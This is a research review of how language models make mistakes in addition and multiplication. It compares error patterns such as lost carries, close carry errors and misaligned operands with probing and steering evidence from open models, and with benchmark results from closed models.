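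These scores weight every circle equally, unlike real networks. In GPT-J, the circles with longer periods are larger, and a straight line also represents the number's size. Both make it easier to tell 85 from 95. Still, the scores show that "the model uses circles" is too vague to predict an error pattern, since adding two more circles changes the most likely mistake.

The best-documented errors that keep parity come from multiplication. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The noisy threshold fitted those errors worse than a flat line. But a smaller Qwen model showed a weaker effect, and similarly sized Llama and Gemma models showed none. Multiplication also involves adding many partial products, so the result is a reason to check addition mistakes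 for parity but not evidence about how models add.

### Why an error of ten is ambiguous

A model could answer 85 to 36 + 59 because of a lost carry, a noisy estimate of the sum's size, an estimate from the tens digits alone, a fault in the neurons for the tens digit, or a mix-up on the largest circle. The noisy threshold wouldn't explain this mistake, because Φ is 1.5, halfway between two whole numbers.

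Now suppose the model answers 60 to 47 + 23. The noisy threshold explains this easily. The estimate from the tens digits doesn't, because it gives 69, and the nearest number ending in 0 is 70. A lost carry and a noisy estimate each fit both answers, so neither answer distinguishes those two mechanisms.

Many mistakes together are more useful. The next table shows how 100 off-by-ten mistakes on random two-digit sums would be distributed under four of the models:

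| Model | Mistakes where *s* is exactly 10 | Mistakes where *s* is 10 or more | Answers that are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact last digit, noisy estimate of the whole sum | 9 | 45 | 50 |
| Exact last digit, estimate from the tens digits only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Carry lost at random | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Noisy threshold, σ = 0.05 | 92 | 95 | 5 |

All 100 mistakes are the same size in every row, so a count of off-by-ten errors would be identical under the four mechanisms. The positions of the mistakes differ so much that 20 or 30 mistakes would usually be enough to tell the rows apart, provided that the model used one of these mechanisms and not a mixture.

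The table below sets out what each account predicts and which rival could be mistaken for it:

| Mechanism | Size of the error | Where it occurs | Rival that predicts the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact last digit, noisy estimate of size | 10 too high or too low | Anywhere, whatever *s* is | Circles with a weak largest period |
| Exact last digit, estimate from the tens digits | 10 too high or too low | *s* of 3 or less, or 15 or more | Lost carry, when *s* is 15 or more |
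| Lost carry | 10 too low | *s* of 10 or more | Noisy threshold, when *s* is 10 |
| Noisy threshold | One digit wrong by 1 | Where Φ is close to a whole number | Lookahead, where the next raw sum is 9 |
| One-digit lookahead | None in two-digit sums; 100 in three-digit sums, or 10 if later digits compensate | Where the next raw sum is 9 | Noisy threshold |
| Bag of heuristics | Any | Irregular patches of operand pairs | Any of the others |
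| Circles | A multiple of 10, or an even number | No fixed place | Noisy estimate of size |

The location of an error distinguishes the mechanisms better than its size does. Whether the answer is too high or too low also helps, since a lost carry never makes it too high.

The position of mistakes is harder to measure than their size, because there must be enough mistakes to cover the different cases. A model that gets 1% of two-digit sums wrong makes only about 100 mistakes across all 10,000, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made none. For strong models, the mistakes have to come from longer sums, where several columns can go wrong at once and the first wrong digit affects the ones after it.

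## Do open models' mistakes match what is inside them?

With an open model, researchers can collect wrong answers, propose a mechanism that would produce them, then look for that mechanism inside the network. Good models rarely get short sums wrong, so most of this work uses sums of three or more numbers, small models, or multiplication.

Comparing a model's mistakes with what is inside it only makes sense if the model adds the same way when it fails as when it succeeds. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, checked this in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B. The same attention heads were active on right and wrong sums. The clearest difference was that the models gave their chosen answer a lower probability when it was wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues suggest that failures and successes differ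 in degree, not in kind, which is encouraging for anyone who can see only a model's mistakes.

### Mistakes in a single digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Every total was below 1,000, so the model could write it as one token. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which often wasn't the units digit. GPT-4o showed similar trends on sums of twenty numbers.

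Levy and Geva give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. A model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They argue that if the model held the total as one quantity with some noise, its mistakes would form a bell curve around 833, with near misses the most common. They suggest that it instead handles the digits separately, as if it had misread one digit of the input.

In another test of this idea, Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compared quantities should do best when the hundreds differ, because the gap is largest. Llama did worst on those pairs, getting 92% right, compared with 97% when the tens differed and 94% when the units did.

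These results are evidence against models representing a number as a single noisy quantity, but they are weaker evidence that models represent its digits separately. An answer that is too low by exactly 10 differs from the right one in a single digit nine times out of ten, whatever caused the error. A lost carry, an exact last digit combined with a rough estimate of size, and the waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL could all produce it. Misses of 100 or 200 are harder to explain by a rough estimate of size, but circles could still produce them, because 633, 733 and 833 share a position on every circle whose period divides 100.

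Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained probes to turn the network's activity into points on circles with ten places, one circle for each digit. After training on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit of the remaining numbers 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The same method scored below 20% in most other number bases. A single circle with 2,000 places, one for each number, worked less than 1% of the time, which Levy and Geva took as a sign that the networks don't store whole values precisely.

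That last step doesn't hold up. On a circle with 2,000 places, neighbouring numbers are 0.18 degrees apart, so a tiny error is enough to misread the number. Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe that combines many waves with different periods. It recovered whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in nearly all of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, including numbers it hadn't been trained on. The networks seem to hold enough information for both descriptions, and which one a probe finds depends on how it was designed.

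The digit circles affect what Llama writes. Half a turn on a circle with ten places adds 5 to a digit, so turning the tens circle that far should change 375 to 325. Levy and Geva made this change while Llama was completing prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", for every number up to 999 and every digit. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random substitution would succeed 0.1% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the network may also hold the number in other forms. Their experiment altered an input number, whereas the mistakes that prompted it were in sums, so it doesn't show whether misread operands cause wrong sums.

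### Numbers that the network stores badly

Kadlčík and colleagues studied this question using embeddings. An embedding is the fixed list of values a network starts from when it reads a particular token, so a model with one token for each number up to 999 has one embedding for each number. They noted which embeddings their probe misread, had the models add pairs of numbers from 1 to 499, and counted how many of the wrong sums included a misread number.

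| Model | Sums wrong | Wrong sums that include a misread number |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.2% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1% | 21.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The last column is hard to interpret without knowing how common the misread numbers are. If a probe misread a tenth of all numbers, 19% of all sums would include one, so about 19% of the mistakes would too, even if misreading had no effect. For Llama 3 1B, the probe failed on 0, 4, 977 and 999, and only 4 could appear as an operand in this test. Any one number appears in about 0.4% of the sums. If those four are the full list, sums with a 4 are more than ten times as common among the mistakes as among all sums.

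The researchers then adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers in Llama 3 1B until the probe could read them, and changed nothing else in the model. Errors on additions that involved the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is better evidence than the table because it shows that how a number is stored causes some of the mistakes. But about three quarters of the addition errors remained, and the test covered only four numbers in one small model.

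This kind of fault would mislead someone who had only the answers. Suppose a model gets 4 + 312 wrong and 5 + 311 right, although both sums are 316. The cause could be one faulty entry in the model's list of numbers, and the addition itself could work in any of the proposed ways. But from the answers alone, the model would seem to use a bag of heuristics with no rule for 4 + 312.

OLMo 2 32B got 99.95% of the sums right, even though its embeddings don't follow the wave pattern and the wave-based probe reads them poorly. This suggests that a network may not need neatly circular embeddings to add well.

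### A noisy carry

*The Shape of Addition* is the fullest attempt to connect mistakes with activity inside a network. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit because that mistake could cause later ones.

Under the noisy threshold account, the model finds the carry by rounding down a noisy estimate of the carry potential Φ, whether there are two operands or three. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. With three operands the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so noise can make it wrong by pushing the estimate across either of two thresholds, 1 and 2.

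In one mistake printed in the paper, the model had to add 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401, which makes 1315288899060. It wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 in place of an 8. The six columns further right add up to 899,060, so Φ at that point was 0.899. The carry into that column should have been 0, but the model added 1.

The model's full answer was 1315289000060. A strict column method would have ended it with 899060, making the error exactly a million. Ending with 000060 instead kept the error to 101,000. Similarly, an open model that starts the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 may go on to write 400. Noise at the threshold doesn't explain the zeros, because the first of them should have been 8, and a carry that was off by one would have made it 7 or 9. The later digits seem to depend on the approximate total. The researchers' sensible rule of stopping at the first mistake excludes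 this behaviour from their data.

They studied the fifth digit most closely, and 657 of the 705 mistakes there were off by one. When they grouped the digits by carry potential, the error rate rose sharply near 1 and 2 and was lowest about halfway between whole numbers. Bie and colleagues found the same close carry errors in closed models. With σ at about 0.05, the account's formula fitted these error rates with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was about 0.7 for Qwen3-8B, which added twelve-digit numbers, and for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

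The account describes where mistakes fall better than how many there are. With σ at 0.05, a model should get about 4% of carries wrong. If mistakes in different columns were independent, Qwen3-4B should then get about two thirds of whole sums right. It got 28% right. One-digit lookahead gives a different figure. With three operands, that rule has to guess whenever the next raw sum is 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens in 20% of columns, and half of the guesses are wrong. The same rough calculation for all three models gives:

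| Model and length of operands | Fitted σ | Whole sums right, noisy threshold | Whole sums right, one-digit lookahead | Whole sums actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ten digits | 0.05 | 67% | 39% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ten digits | 0.07 | 56% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, twelve digits | 0.05 | 61% | 31% | 56% |

The noisy threshold comes close for Qwen3-8B, while lookahead is far off. Lookahead comes closer for the two smaller models, although they do worse than either account allows. A peak in the error rate near whole numbers doesn't rule out lookahead, because lookahead guesses only on raw sums that put Φ between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2. Its peaks would be broader than those from small amounts of noise. The smaller models may make some mistakes of each kind, or their noise may vary from column to column.

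### Looking for the carry inside Qwen

The researchers next examined the activity in Qwen3-4B's final layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit. They reduced this activity, which consists of 2,560 numbers, to a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar points together. The map had ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster contained separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2.

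Points whose raw sums ended in the same digit formed a thread through neighbouring clusters. If the raw sum ends in 1, for example, the thread runs from the cluster for 1 (no carry) through the cluster for 2 (a carry of 1) to the cluster for 3 (a carry of 2). Position along a thread changed smoothly with Φ. Most mistakes lay between clusters, where the model was partway from one carry to the next.

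Flattened maps can show structure that isn't there, so the researchers checked theirs against other methods. A second mapping method gave the same picture. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, showed the ten clusters but not the strands, and its two dimensions captured only about 18% of the variation. Distances measured in all 2,560 dimensions also put the points in order of Φ.

They then tried to push the model across a threshold. They took the thread for raw sums ending in 3, found the direction that leads from the average activity for a carry of 1 (digit 4) to the average for a carry of 2 (digit 5), and moved individual cases along it. They print four:

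| Φ | Right digit | Model's digit | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 upwards |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 downwards |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 upwards |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 downwards |

It is unsurprising that the pushes worked, because moving last-layer activity from the average for a 4 towards the average for a 5 should, on almost any account of addition, make a network write 5. The sizes of the pushes are more informative. Smaller pushes were enough to change the two mistaken digits than the two correct ones, which fits the idea that mistakes sit close to a boundary, though there were only four cases.

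To find which part of the calculation fails, the researchers trained one probe to read the last digit of the raw sum and another to read Φ, then used the two readings to work out each digit of the answer. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the Φ reading with the true carry, and to 90.5% when they replaced the raw-sum reading with the true raw sum. Because supplying the carry helped more, they conclude that the carry is the bottleneck.

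The conclusion is plausible, but the test depends on how well each probe works. The probe for Φ estimated a continuous quantity, which the researchers rounded down, so a small misreading near a threshold counted as a wrong carry. In another of their tests, a probe trained to read the carry directly as 0, 1 or 2 got 96.8% right, close to the 98.6% for the raw sum. Some of the gap between 96.0% and 90.5% may therefore come from how they read the carry rather than from the model.

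Some mistakes are not carry mistakes. On a set in which half the model's digits were wrong, a probe for the full raw sum, which ranges from 0 to 27, was right 89% of the time. Where the probe failed, the mistakes were scattered over the map and followed no thread. The researchers treat these as a separate, rarer kind of failure, in which the model may have added the column itself wrongly.

They also examined small networks that Quirke and colleagues had trained only to add. A network that hadn't finished training showed the same peaks near whole numbers and the same continuous threads. In the fully trained version, the digits had separated into isolated clusters. Quirke and colleagues had found that their accurate networks sort columns into three definite states. An unfinished network of this kind makes errors in the same places as Qwen, which weakens the case for the noisy threshold account.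 An imperfectly learned carry may produce this error curve whatever procedure the network is learning.

### Multiplication breaks the pattern

If the noisy threshold described how models handle carries in general, it should also describe multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two two-digit numbers. The best fit had a σ of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

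The formula might not transfer to multiplication, where Φ can be much larger. In a sum of three numbers, Φ is always below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds two products of 81 and a carry of 8 from the units column to make 170, so Φ for the next column is 17. The model also has to work out the partial products before it can add them, and a mistake in either step produces a wrong digit. The models did better on products that need no carries, such as 40 × 22, so carries still matter.

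Evidence from inside GPT-J also suggests that multiplication is different from addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's activity for an operand with a helix approximating it, the replacement had 86% of the original's effect on sums, but only 66% on multiplication by 1.5. They conclude that the helix doesn't capture everything the network uses for some tasks.

The mistakes that Bolton and colleagues did find tended to keep the parity of the correct digit. In the tens column, 92.7% of 3,542 wrong digits did so, against a baseline of about 44% calculated from the digits the model tends to write. In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits kept the parity, but the baseline was already 79.1% because three in four products are even and the model's answers also tend to be even.

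The pattern reversed further left. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, as in addition, although only the longest products have digits there. One model can therefore make two kinds of mistake in different columns of the same task, and pooling all the columns would obscure the difference.

A circle with period 20 could explain the parity result, because it represents the answer's remainder on division by 20, which determines both the units digit and whether the tens digit is odd or even. Researchers have found neurons for such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. But in Llama 3.2 3B, from the same family, only 45.2% of wrong tens digits had the right parity, and in Gemma 4 E2B 44.0% did, both about what chance would give. So the smaller Llama model doesn't make the kind of mistakes that the circle found in the larger one would explain.

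How the models read numbers doesn't explain this. Gemma and Qwen both use single-digit tokens, and putting spaces between the digits to make Llama do the same had no effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma, which got 25% and 29% of products right, may have been too inaccurate to show any pattern. That is possible, but Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity. Accuracy doesn't predict the pattern within the Qwen family either, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than the 2B model (61% against 56%) but kept parity less often (69.5%). Nobody has yet looked inside these models to see whether a circle is responsible.

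### Right answers inside wrong ones

It is harder to infer a mechanism from a mistake if the network had the right answer but wrote something else. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, examined this in Gemma 2 2B, using 800 sums of two three-digit numbers. They trained probes on the activity at the "=" token to find the hundreds digit. In the last layers, their better probes were about 92% accurate at recovering the digit the model was about to write. Probes trained to find the correct digit did about as well, even though the model had got half of the sums wrong.

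A probe could, in principle, read the operands and compute the sum itself. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where probes could read the individual digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. Although the operands were available there, probes for the digit of the answer worked only much later in the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network probably holds partial, noisy information about the right answer, which a probe can clean up but the network's own final step sometimes doesn't.

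This fits the noisy threshold quite well. If the activity lies near the boundary between two digits, the right digit is usually one of the two, and the probe only has to choose the correct side. *The Shape of Addition* reports that a probe for the right digit was 94.9% accurate, while a probe for the digit Qwen3-4B wrote was 98.8% accurate. Using the probes to override digits that looked inconsistent corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and spoiled about 2% of the right ones. The share of fully correct sums rose only from 28% to 32%. Most of the information needed to avoid a mistake was either missing or not in a form that the probes could use.

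*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for subtraction, multiplication and division, but not for addition, because the model made no addition mistakes in this test. Probes could read the right result from at least one layer in 57% of wrong subtractions, 26% of wrong multiplications and 94% of wrong divisions. These counts are generous, because a probe in any layer could succeed. The division figure is still remarkable, since the model got only 6% of divisions right and, judging by its answers alone, couldn't divide.

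Štefánik and colleagues also took multiplications and divisions that three models had got wrong and steered the models towards the activity pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the model and layer. The researchers supplied the right answers and chose the best steering strength for each layer, so a model couldn't fix its own mistakes this way. But the experiment shows that the later layers use the pattern the probes detect.

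Conversely, a network can answer correctly while a probe fails to find what it should have computed. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, further trained Llama 3.2 1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits, until it got 94.4% of new sums right. They then probed it on sums of numbers up to 999. Just before the model wrote its answer, probes could read the last digit of the first operand 87.0% of the time and that of the second 98.1% of the time, but they found the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

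This seems to be a problem for any account in which a model works out an exact last digit before it answers. One partial explanation is that Llama writes a four-digit total as two tokens, so for about half of these sums the last digit belonged to the second token and the model didn't need it yet. For the other half, the whole answer was one token, so the last digit had to be ready. The network may have held it in a form that the probe couldn't detect or at a different point in the calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a related and larger model, individual neurons track each of the ten last digits.

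Barman and colleagues then trained another copy of the model with extra numerical information in its inputs and extra training targets for digits and carries. Probes could now read the last digit of the sum 84.8% of the time. Accuracy on numbers of the trained length rose only from 94.4% to 97.7%. It rose from 0.1% to 26.7% on numbers one or two digits longer and stayed close to zero on numbers three or four digits longer. On sums of the trained length, the two models' accuracy therefore differed by only about three points, although their internal records of the last digit were almost completely different.

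## What mistakes do closed models make on long sums?

*AI-rithmetic*, which Bie and colleagues at Google published in February 2026, is the most detailed collection of the sums that closed models get wrong. It measures how many sums are correct and also sorts the wrong answers by type. Other studies of closed models often measure only how many sums are correct. For example, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the share of correct sums at each length for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

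### Ten thousand sums per model

The researchers asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer", with random numbers in place of A and B. Both numbers had the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, and each model got 100 sums at each length. Other wordings didn't give significantly better results.

The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and one open model, Gemma 3 27B.

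The grading was lenient. The researchers removed any commas, picked out the run of digits closest to the right answer, and accepted the reply if that run matched the answer exactly. If the sum was 1234, a reply that offered both 1234 and 9999 passed, but "1 234" with a space failed.

Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini with code did much better because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

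The study doesn't report how much hidden reasoning the models did before they replied. The instruction "Write just the answer" restricts only the visible reply, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they write it. Some of their wrong answers may therefore come from mistakes in that hidden reasoning. A later benchmark study, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), runs Gemini 3 at both a minimal and a high thinking setting to isolate the effect of hidden reasoning.

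### Shifted operands

A misalignment error is an answer that matches the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Shifting the second number one place to the right amounts to adding 5555550 and 123456, which gives 5679006. Shifting the first number one place to the right instead gives 1790115.

Bie and colleagues calculated the shifted sums for every shift of up to ten places in either direction. They called an answer misaligned if its first six digits matched those of any shifted sum. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make more mistakes as they write. They estimated that a random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries.

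But wrong answers aren't random, so the test is looser than that figure suggests. When the shift is six places or more, the shifted sum normally begins with the first six digits of one operand, as in 555555123456, the example shifted by six places. The researchers excluded only answers that copied an operand in full, so an answer that began by copying an operand and then went wrong in some other way would count as misaligned. This probably affects few cases, because most models usually shifted by one place or three.

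In every model except GPT-5, nearly all the shifts moved the second number to the right, as if the first number were the longer one. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from people, who commonly write the longer number first.

None of the proposed mechanisms for adding predicts misalignment errors, because they all start with the right digits in the right columns. A misaligned answer suggests that the network fetched the wrong digits, and it fetches digits mainly with its attention layers. We can therefore learn little from these errors about how a model adds the digits once it has them.

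### Carries at the borderline

To find close carry errors, where a carry goes wrong beside a column that adds up to 9 or 10, the researchers compared each wrong answer with the right one from left to right and looked only at the first wrong digit. They give four examples:

| Sum | Close carry error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 19 = 29 | A tens digit of 3 | The units add up to 9 |
| 11 + 19 = 30 | A tens digit of 2 | The units add up to 10 |
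| 10 + 10 = 20 | None possible | The units add up to 0 |
| 199 + 199 = 398 | None possible | The tens add up to 19 |

In the last example, the incoming carry raises the tens column from 18 to 19. Because only the first wrong digit matters, 302 and 392 both count as close carry errors for 147 + 255 = 402.

Some models also produced what the researchers call runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the right one and sometimes thousands of digits long. The researchers counted an answer that fitted several types under the first that applied, in the order runaway, misalignment, close carry. The order made little difference because, across all models, only 543 answers fitted both misalignment and close carry, while 8,081 fitted only misalignment and 9,347 fitted only close carry.

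Each model's mistakes divide as follows:

| Model | Misalignment or close carry errors | All other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Close carry errors made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignment errors. So of these three models, Claude gives the most evidence about carrying.

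On sums of 40 to 80 digits, the researchers measured how many single-digit changes would turn each wrong answer into the right one. Close carry answers usually needed few changes, while misaligned answers needed many. So after getting a carry wrong, a model usually still got most of the later digits right.

Some mistakes are neither close carry errors nor misalignment errors. In an example from a presentation of *A model of errors in transformers*, a language model answers 12556479065 to 9627541239 + 2928938366. The correct answer is 12556479605, so the model seems to have swapped a 6 and a 0. The first wrong digit is too small by 6, and the first eight digits are right, so the answer fits neither type.

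### GPT-5 and multiples of three

GPT-5 did clearly better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, especially long ones. This is because GPT-5, like older GPT models, reads numbers in groups of three digits from the left. Numbers of other lengths end in a token of one or two digits. For example, the ten-digit number 9627541239 leaves its final 9 in a token by itself.

The researchers then checked whether the rate of misalignment errors rose and fell in cycles as the numbers got longer. They found a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Gemini models or Gemma. They had to use Anthropic's token-counting service to infer how Claude splits numbers, and its counts fit groups of three digits. Google's service counts one token per digit for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models and Gemma by one,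 which in each case is the length of a full token.

Bie and colleagues infer that misalignment may get worse when a number's tokens have different lengths. They don't conclude that single-digit tokens are better, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may help, but less when the last token is short.

It isn't obvious why a short last token would make a model shift a number, since the tokenizer splits two numbers of the same length in the same way and their tokens line up. Still, this is an example of how the way a model reads numbers affects its mistakes. Singh and Strouse had already found this effect in older GPT models, whose accuracy had no clear link to the number of carries.

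### The same chance of failing at every close carry

In the simplest description Bie and colleagues offer, a model fails at each close carry with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before.

To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. These typically have about 75 digits, because roughly one column in five produces a close carry. They kept only the sums that a model got right or got wrong because of a close carry error, and chose *p* to match the share it got wrong. Then they counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first mistake.

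If *p* were 5%, the model would make its first mistake at the first close carry in 5% of sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%. It would get 46% of the sums right.

The real counts were often close to this pattern, and Gemma 3 27B fitted it especially well. The main exception was at the end of the sum, where several models failed less often at the last close carry than the pattern predicts. This is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. Carries may also be easier to decide when only a few columns remain to the right, though the study didn't test that.

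The good fit doesn't show that all close carries are equally hard. If a randomly chosen half of them failed 10% of the time and the rest never failed, first mistakes would be spread through the sums just as if every close carry failed 5% of the time. The test shows that errors at different close carries are largely independent, but not what makes a carry fail.

The test also covers only one number of close carries, so it can't show whether *p* stays the same as sums get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that accuracy doesn't fit a formula in which each output token fails independently with the same chance. It proposes that small errors of attention add up over the length of the text until they cross a threshold. Its formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions *q* in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With *q* = 2, the accuracy on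 numbers of length *c* is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

If the two formulas agree at 20 digits, they differ a great deal at other lengths:

| Length | Independent failures | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 80% | 98% |
| 20 digits | 63% | 63% |
| 40 digits | 40% | 22% |

The accumulating-noise formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition, with hidden reasoning switched on. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro at all. The researchers suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro used different methods for sums of different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the models split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure. The formula then fitted all three models.

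This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the new prompt changed more than the consistency of the method. If they are right, a collection of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes on sums of all lengths contains errors from several methods.

### Three explanations for a close carry error

The name "close carry error" suggests that a model does long addition and sometimes slips, but if it lost each carry with the same small probability, only about 27% of the lost carries would produce a close carry error. With random digits, 19% of carries come from a column that adds up to exactly 10, and losing one of these produces a close carry error. Some other lost carries would also count, because a carry lost before a column of 9 makes the next carry disappear too. The share would also be about 27% if the model added carries at random where none belong.

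Random slips, then, would cause nearly three other carry errors for every close carry error. Claude Opus 4.1 made far fewer than that. More than half of its mistakes were close carry errors, and only 12.1% were neither close carry nor misalignment errors. The slips must be concentrated in columns that add up to 9 or 10, which the one-parameter description assumes but doesn't explain.

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes a rule, one-digit lookahead, that offers an explanation for close carry errors. Under this rule, the model guesses only when the next column has a raw sum of 9. Depending on the incoming carry, that column totals 9 or 10, so every first mistake caused by a wrong guess is a close carry error. But with random digits, only 53% of close carries have a raw sum of 9. The others have a raw sum of 8 with an incoming carry or 10 without one, and in those cases the next column alone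 determines whether there is a carry.

A noisy estimate of size also explains why mistakes cluster where the carry is borderline. The hundreds digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether 47 + 55 is at least 100. The sum is 102, so a slightly low estimate would lose the carry. In 154 + 252, the last two digits give 106, which is safer but still close. In the terms of *The Shape of Addition*, the carry potential Φ is always between 0.9 and 1 when a column sum is 9, and between 1 and 1.1 when it is 10. If the noise is small, nearly all the mistakes will therefore be close carry errors.

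One-digit lookahead can't fail on 154 + 252, but Bie and colleagues count mistakes on it together with those on 147 + 255, because the tens column adds up to 10 in both. The next table shows how the close carry errors would divide if the digits were random and the noise were 0.05, the level fitted to Qwen3-4B:

| Column sum | How it arises | Example | Equal chance at every close carry | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate |
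|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9, no carry in | 142 + 253 | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| 9 | 8, carry in | 147 + 245 | 24% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 9, carry in | 147 + 255 | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| 10 | 10, no carry in | 154 + 252 | 24% | 0% | 14% |

The rows differ a lot between the explanations, but the study's published tally combines the first two rows and the last two, and each pair adds up to 50% in all three columns. Errors at a column sum of 9 would therefore be about as common as errors at 10 whichever explanation is right, so the tally can't distinguish lookahead from a noisy estimate. The researchers could separate the rows by recounting their errors by raw sum, which can be calculated from the operands.

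The tally puts some limit on how noisy a model's estimates could be. If they were very rough, the model would also lose many carries at a column sum of 11 and add many at 8. But errors at 9 and 10 were much more frequent than any other combination.

The noisy-estimate idea also has two versions. If a model estimates the size of the whole answer, 199 + 199 = 398 should be risky because 398 is close to 400. The study doesn't count a wrong first digit there as a close carry error, because the tens column adds up to 19. Such errors would be rare in the tally even if models often got these sums wrong, since with random digits a column sum of 10 is 19 times as common as a column sum of 19. To test this version, researchers would need to compare error rates at each column sum, not numbers of errors.

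### Do models know the rules of addition?

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, used 100,000 sums with numbers of up to 20 digits to test whether models behave as if they follow a rule. For example, a model that knows the rule should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, and should still be able to add if other symbols replace the digits.

Replacing the digits made models fail almost completely:

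| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and haven't learned the rule. The test shows that the models' skill is tied to ordinary digits, but we would expect that under every proposed mechanism. There is no reason to expect a network with a reliable circuit for adding number tokens to have the same circuit for arbitrary letters. To use its normal method, it would have to translate every letter into a digit, add, and translate the answer back.

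Models that reason at length before answering lost less when symbols replaced digits. On a measure of column-by-column addition, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.4% with ordinary digits to 0.1% with symbols, while a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 fell only from 45.5% to 39.6%. A model that can write out its steps can apparently apply the addition rule to new symbols fairly well compared with its own performance on digits.

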